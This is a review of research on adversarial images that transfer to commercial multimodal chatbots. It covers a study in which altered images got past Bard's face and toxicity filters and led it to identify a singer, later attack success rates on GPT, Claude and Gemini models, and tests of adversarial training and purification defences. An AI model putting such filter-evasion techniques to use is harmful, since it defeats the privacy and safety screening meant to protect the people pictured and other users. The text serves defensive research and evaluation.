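The alteration that gets an image past a filter can also spoil Bard's description of it. Dong and colleagues say they could find images that passed and that Bard then described correctly, but the 36% counts every image that evaded the filter, whether or not the description was accurate. The harm from such a description depends on the image. One example in the South China Morning Post is a photograph of soldiers holding guns, which many services would accept unaltered. In another, Bard identified a Korean singer,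 which is the sort of answer the face filter was meant to prevent. The privacy failure seems more worrying, because the user can learn something new from it, while someone who gets a description of a violent picture already has the picture.

The team tested only Bard's filters. Bing Chat refused 30% of the altered photographs, which suggests that it had some screening of its own. But those photographs showed ordinary objects, so the refusals don't indicate how well Bing Chat would have blocked images of faces or violence.

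### What the press made of it

The text description attack tries to make a chatbot describe an ordinary photograph wrongly, and it did so on Bard in 10% of cases. The filter tests were a separate experiment. The Decoder misunderstood this and presented the study as showing how easily users could bypass the safety mechanisms of multimodal models in general. It described the text description attack as a way to make models respond to requests they should have rejected. The researchers also chose the 100 toxic images by hand, not at random as the article said. A different selection could have been easier or harder for the filter, which could have changed the 36% figure.

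The South China Morning Post reported the text attack correctly, but for the face filter it gave only the 38% result and left out the three much lower figures. It also said the 22%, 26% and 86% rates came from 200 adversarial images, a number it took from the released code. The rates come from 100 images, and the difference matters because doubling the sample would have narrowed the intervals by about 30%.

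The newspaper ran a headline about criminals exploiting weak spots, but noted in its report that the paper did not detail how they might do so. Dong and colleagues themselves called the image description task "not very harmful in some sense" and cited other studies for the danger that adversarial inputs could break a model's safety training. They left for future work the question of whether a transfer attack could do that to a closed commercial chatbot.

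## Do later models and defences withstand such images?

Other researchers now use the 200 adversarial images that Dong and colleagues released with their code as a test set called Attack-Bard. Because the images never change, they allow a rough comparison of models released at different times, but they understate what a newer attack could do to those models.

### The 2023 images on other models

Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, tested twelve open MLLMs and GPT-4V on Attack-Bard. They also tested photographs with random noise, a control that the Bard test lacked. An attack counted as successful only if the model failed to mention the main object under all four wordings of the request. On average, the twelve open models failed in this way on 16% of the clean photographs, 20% of the noisy ones and 54% of the Attack-Bard images. If the noise was about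 as strong as the perturbations, most of the increase in failures came from the calculated direction of the changes, not from added graininess.

GPT-4V missed the object in 30% of the Attack-Bard images and refused another 16%. With random noise, it missed 4% and refused 8%. All the GPT-4V percentages are even numbers, which suggests 50 images per condition. On that assumption, the 95% intervals for the miss rates are about 19–44% for Attack-Bard and 1–14% for noise, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

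The 30% is harder to reconcile with the 45% that Dong and colleagues measured on GPT-4V. Tu and colleagues gave GPT-4V only images that had already misled four versions of LLaVA, which should have raised the rate. Their stricter scoring probably lowered it, and OpenAI may have updated the model between the two studies. Chance alone would also produce a gap this wide about 8% of the time.

The open models' results ranged from 15.5% for CogVLM to 86% for InternLM-X. InternLM-X has the same type of vision encoder as InstructBLIP, a close relative of the surrogate BLIP-2, so its result fits the view that attacks transfer best between similar encoders. But the attack can work without a similar encoder. Fuyu, which has no separate vision encoder, missed the object in 50% of the attacked images, compared with 28.5% of the noisy ones.

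### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers can let them do so for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects against attacks. In many of their text-based tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model o1 reasoned for longer.

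In *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a version of o1 with vision had to choose the correct label for each Attack-Bard image. It got 46% wrong, and 39% wrong at the highest reasoning effort shown. Part of this improvement probably has little to do with resisting attacks, because longer reasoning also made o1 more accurate on the clean photographs. The attack also didn't cause every error, since a model can confuse labels as similar as redshank and red-backed sandpiper even when the image is clean.

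McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning helps only if the model's representation of the image is still reasonably accurate. In one of their examples, LLaVA described an attacked photograph of an American coot (a black water bird) as an abstract picture of a person swimming. This description didn't contain enough information to identify the bird, and when they passed it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model chose the label "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot.

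They then compared LLaVA with two versions that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial images. FARE has the hardened encoder from *Robust CLIP*. Delta2 had much more extensive adversarial training, of both the encoder and the complete model. Each question offered 30 possible labels, and the models answered either directly or after describing the image first:

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
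|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The attack lowered LLaVA's score by more than 30 percentage points but did not lower Delta2's. On the attacked images, reasoning raised the scores of both hardened models by about ten points, but LLaVA's by only 6.5. McDonald and colleagues conclude that robust models gain more from reasoning. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because LLaVA's gain missed their significance threshold of 0.01 but would have passed the more common 0.05. Their other experiments support the same conclusion, however. When they hardened only the vision encoder of InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model, longer reasoning improved its results on Attack-Bard considerably, while the original model improved little.

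A large model that had not been hardened against attacks was still vulnerable. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answered directly, choosing from 1,000 labels, its accuracy fell from 57% on clean images to 13% on attacked ones.

These accuracies are not comparable with o1's because the tests differed. For a closer comparison, McDonald and colleagues had Claude choose labels from the small models' descriptions. With a description from a hardened model, Claude was more accurate even at low effort than o1 was at maximum reasoning. This is a striking result for such small models, although they had Claude's help.

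Reasoning also gave little protection against a stronger attack on 2026 models. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 44.5% of the attack images succeeded on GPT-5.4 and 46.1% on its reasoning variant. The rates without and with reasoning were 76.8% and 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 50.8% and 51.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

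### More surrogates, stronger attacks

Part of the same Tsinghua group later tested on a much larger scale whether more surrogates help, as the small trial on Bard had suggested. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (not the Liu and Chen who attacked Clarifai in 2016), computed targeted attacks with SSA-CWA on up to 64 open image classifiers. For $T$ surrogates, the success rate on unseen classifiers roughly followed

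$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the number of surrogates therefore adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 to 64 gains about as much as going from one to two. The rule has to break down before the rate reaches 100%.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the attacker's shortfall on unseen models eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of surrogates. The typical shortfall in their formula is about $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of colour values in the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the formula gives about 1,176 for 64 surrogates. The losses in the experiments ranged only from about 0 to 10, so the theorem is not useful for ensembles of this size. The team acknowledges that the logarithmic rule comes from the experiments, not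 the theorem.

The optimisation method also mattered. When the ordinary momentum method was used with many surrogates, the gradients largely cancelled out and the search stalled. CWA avoided this, which is a better argument for it than the small differences measured on Bard.

Using twelve versions of CLIP and the budget of 16/255, Liu and colleagues got GPT-4o to mention a cat in 99% of the altered photographs and a car in 52%, with ships, deer and birds in between. At 8/255, the rates were 58% for cats and 22% for cars. The success of a targeted attack evidently depends a good deal on the target object.

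Yuan and colleagues ran SSA-CWA as a baseline on six closed models from 2025 and 2026, and it succeeded on none of the 100 images tested on each. But in their test, the attack had to reproduce the content of a particular second photograph, which is much harder than getting a model to mention a cat, and the target models were newer. Knowing which method an attack uses is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work.

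Their own, stronger method also depended on having several surrogates. When they replaced its three encoders with one, the mean success rate on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 60% to 14%. Success also depended on the perturbation budget. The three-encoder version succeeded only 4% of the time at 4/255 and 28% at 8/255.

### The 2026 results and the 22%

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the highest success rates on recent commercial models, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack makes one photograph's embedding resemble another's, both as a whole and in its parts. They used 1,000 pairs of photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested the newest models in August 2026.

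| Newer model | Success rate | Older model from the same company | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | GPT-5.5 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | GPT-5.5 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | GPT-5.5 | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models resisted the attack only modestly better than the older ones. Some of this improvement may be an artefact, because Jia and colleagues chose the attack's settings according to what worked best on the older models.

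The attack is much stronger than the one used on Bard, and success is defined differently, so the table doesn't show that these models are three times as fragile as Bard. Jia and colleagues had each model caption the altered photograph and the target photograph, then asked GPT-4o to rate the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as success. If a model mistook a panda for a teapot when the target was a bus, the attack would succeed by the Bard test's standard but fail by this one. But a caption could also score 0.5 while still describing part of the original photograph.

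Coincidental similarity between the two photographs is not much of a problem at this threshold, since the weakest attack in the comparison succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on the six older commercial models. The measurements also seem mostly reproducible. Jia et al. and Yuan et al. both tested five earlier attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and their success rates differed by at most 2.3 percentage points for four of the five. The exception was AdvDiffVLM, which succeeded 27.7% of the time in one test and 1% in the other on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jia et al. had not held that attack to the 16/255 budget, which may explain the gap.

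The threshold itself matters much more. Yuan and colleagues reported their results at several values:

| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | Similarity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% |

For GPT-5.4, the same images and captions give a rate of either three quarters or less than half. The average similarity also limits how many captions could match the target almost exactly. It was 0.411 for GPT-5.4. If $s$ is the share of captions scoring above 0.9, then even with every other caption at the bottom of its range,

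$$0.3(0.754 - 0.445) + 0.5(0.445 - s) + 0.9s \le 0.411$$

which gives $s \le 0.24$. At a threshold of 0.9, the 44.5% would therefore fall to 24% or less. The same calculation for the five newest models in Jia and colleagues' test gives upper limits of about 48% to 60%. The attacks often change what a model reports seeing, but much less often make it describe the target photograph closely.

### Adversarial training

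Dong and colleagues objected to adversarial training as a defence for large models because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, takes a lot of computation and generalises poorly to other kinds of alteration. Later results support the first objection. With reasoning, LLaVA labelled 82% of the clean photographs correctly and Delta2 72.5%, a loss of 9.5 percentage points. On attacked images, Delta2 was 28.5 points better. If both kinds of error matter equally, Delta2 makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than a quarter of all images are adversarial. Hardly any consumer chatbot faces such a mix, but a service that screens uploads for abuse has more reason to care about attacked images. McDonald and colleagues do not recommend adversarial training for every model either, and think the case for it is strongest in security applications.

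The computation needed for a defence looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2023. Full adversarial training still takes a great deal of it. Zaremba and colleagues mention an image classifier that still got 29% of images wrong after about five billion training examples, under attacks limited to 4/255, a quarter of the perturbation allowed in the Bard attacks. But FARE only needed additional training of the vision encoder, and it closed three quarters of the gap between LLaVA and Delta2 on attacked images when the models answered directly. McDonald and colleagues hardened InternVL's encoder in the same way on a single machine with four graphics processors.

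Protection extends somewhat beyond the size of change used in training, then fades. FARE's encoder had trained only on changes of up to 2/255, yet it helped a lot against Attack-Bard's 16/255 images, though these were made using other models. McDonald and colleagues ran white-box tests and counted the optimisation steps an attacker needed. At 16/255, the attacker needed an average of 5.7 steps against LLaVA and 18.8 against FARE, while Delta2 withstood all 100. At 64/255, a very visible change, the averages were 6.2 steps for LLaVA, 6.7 for FARE and 25.4 for Delta2.

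All of these tests limit how far each colour value may change, so they don't address Dong and colleagues' worry about other kinds of alteration. Zaremba and colleagues share that worry, because developers have to know in advance which changes an attacker might make. They compare the resulting contest over safety training to "whack-a-mole".

### Purification

Dong and colleagues preferred purification, which processes the image before it reaches the model. It requires no retraining, so a company can add it to an existing product. One well-known purifier, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise, in the hope that the perturbation disappears too.

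The companion paper on CWA had already given reason for doubt, since SSA-CWA succeeded 97.5% of the time against an image classifier protected by DiffPure. In the 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues raised the success rate of their targeted attack on a DiffPure-protected classifier by more than 30 percentage points just by using more surrogates. The success rate against adversarially trained classifiers also rose, by more than 20 points. As the number of surrogates grew, the perturbations looked more like the target object. This may be why purifiers work poorly, since a perturbation that resembles part of a cat is harder to remove as noise.

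Jia and colleagues tested six ways of processing the images on six commercial models, with 100 pairs of photographs for each model:

| Processing | Mean success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7% |
| ComDefend (learned) | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 60.5% |
| DISCO (learned) | 58.7% |

Even with the best of these defences, the attack still worked more than half the time. The median filter, which replaces each colour value with the middle value of its immediate neighbourhood, did about as well as the two neural networks trained for the task. Processing the images worked better against weaker attacks. For example, DISCO cut the success rate of an earlier method, M-Attack-v2, from 63.8% to 29.7%.

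These figures may make the defences look better than they are. An attacker who expected a median filter could account for it when computing the perturbation. Even when an attack fails, the model may describe the photograph incorrectly, naming neither the original object nor the target. On this evidence, purification needs little computation but gives only partial protection, and Dong and colleagues were too optimistic in preferring it to adversarial training. The hardened encoders have resisted the Attack-Bard images better, although nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same commercial model.

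### Safety training

Tu and colleagues also tested whether adversarial images could undermine safety training, a risk Dong and colleagues had mentioned. With images designed to do this, toxic answers became 2.1 times as likely on the three open models used to create the images, but rose by only about 5% across all the models tested, so in 2023 the effect largely failed to transfer to other models.
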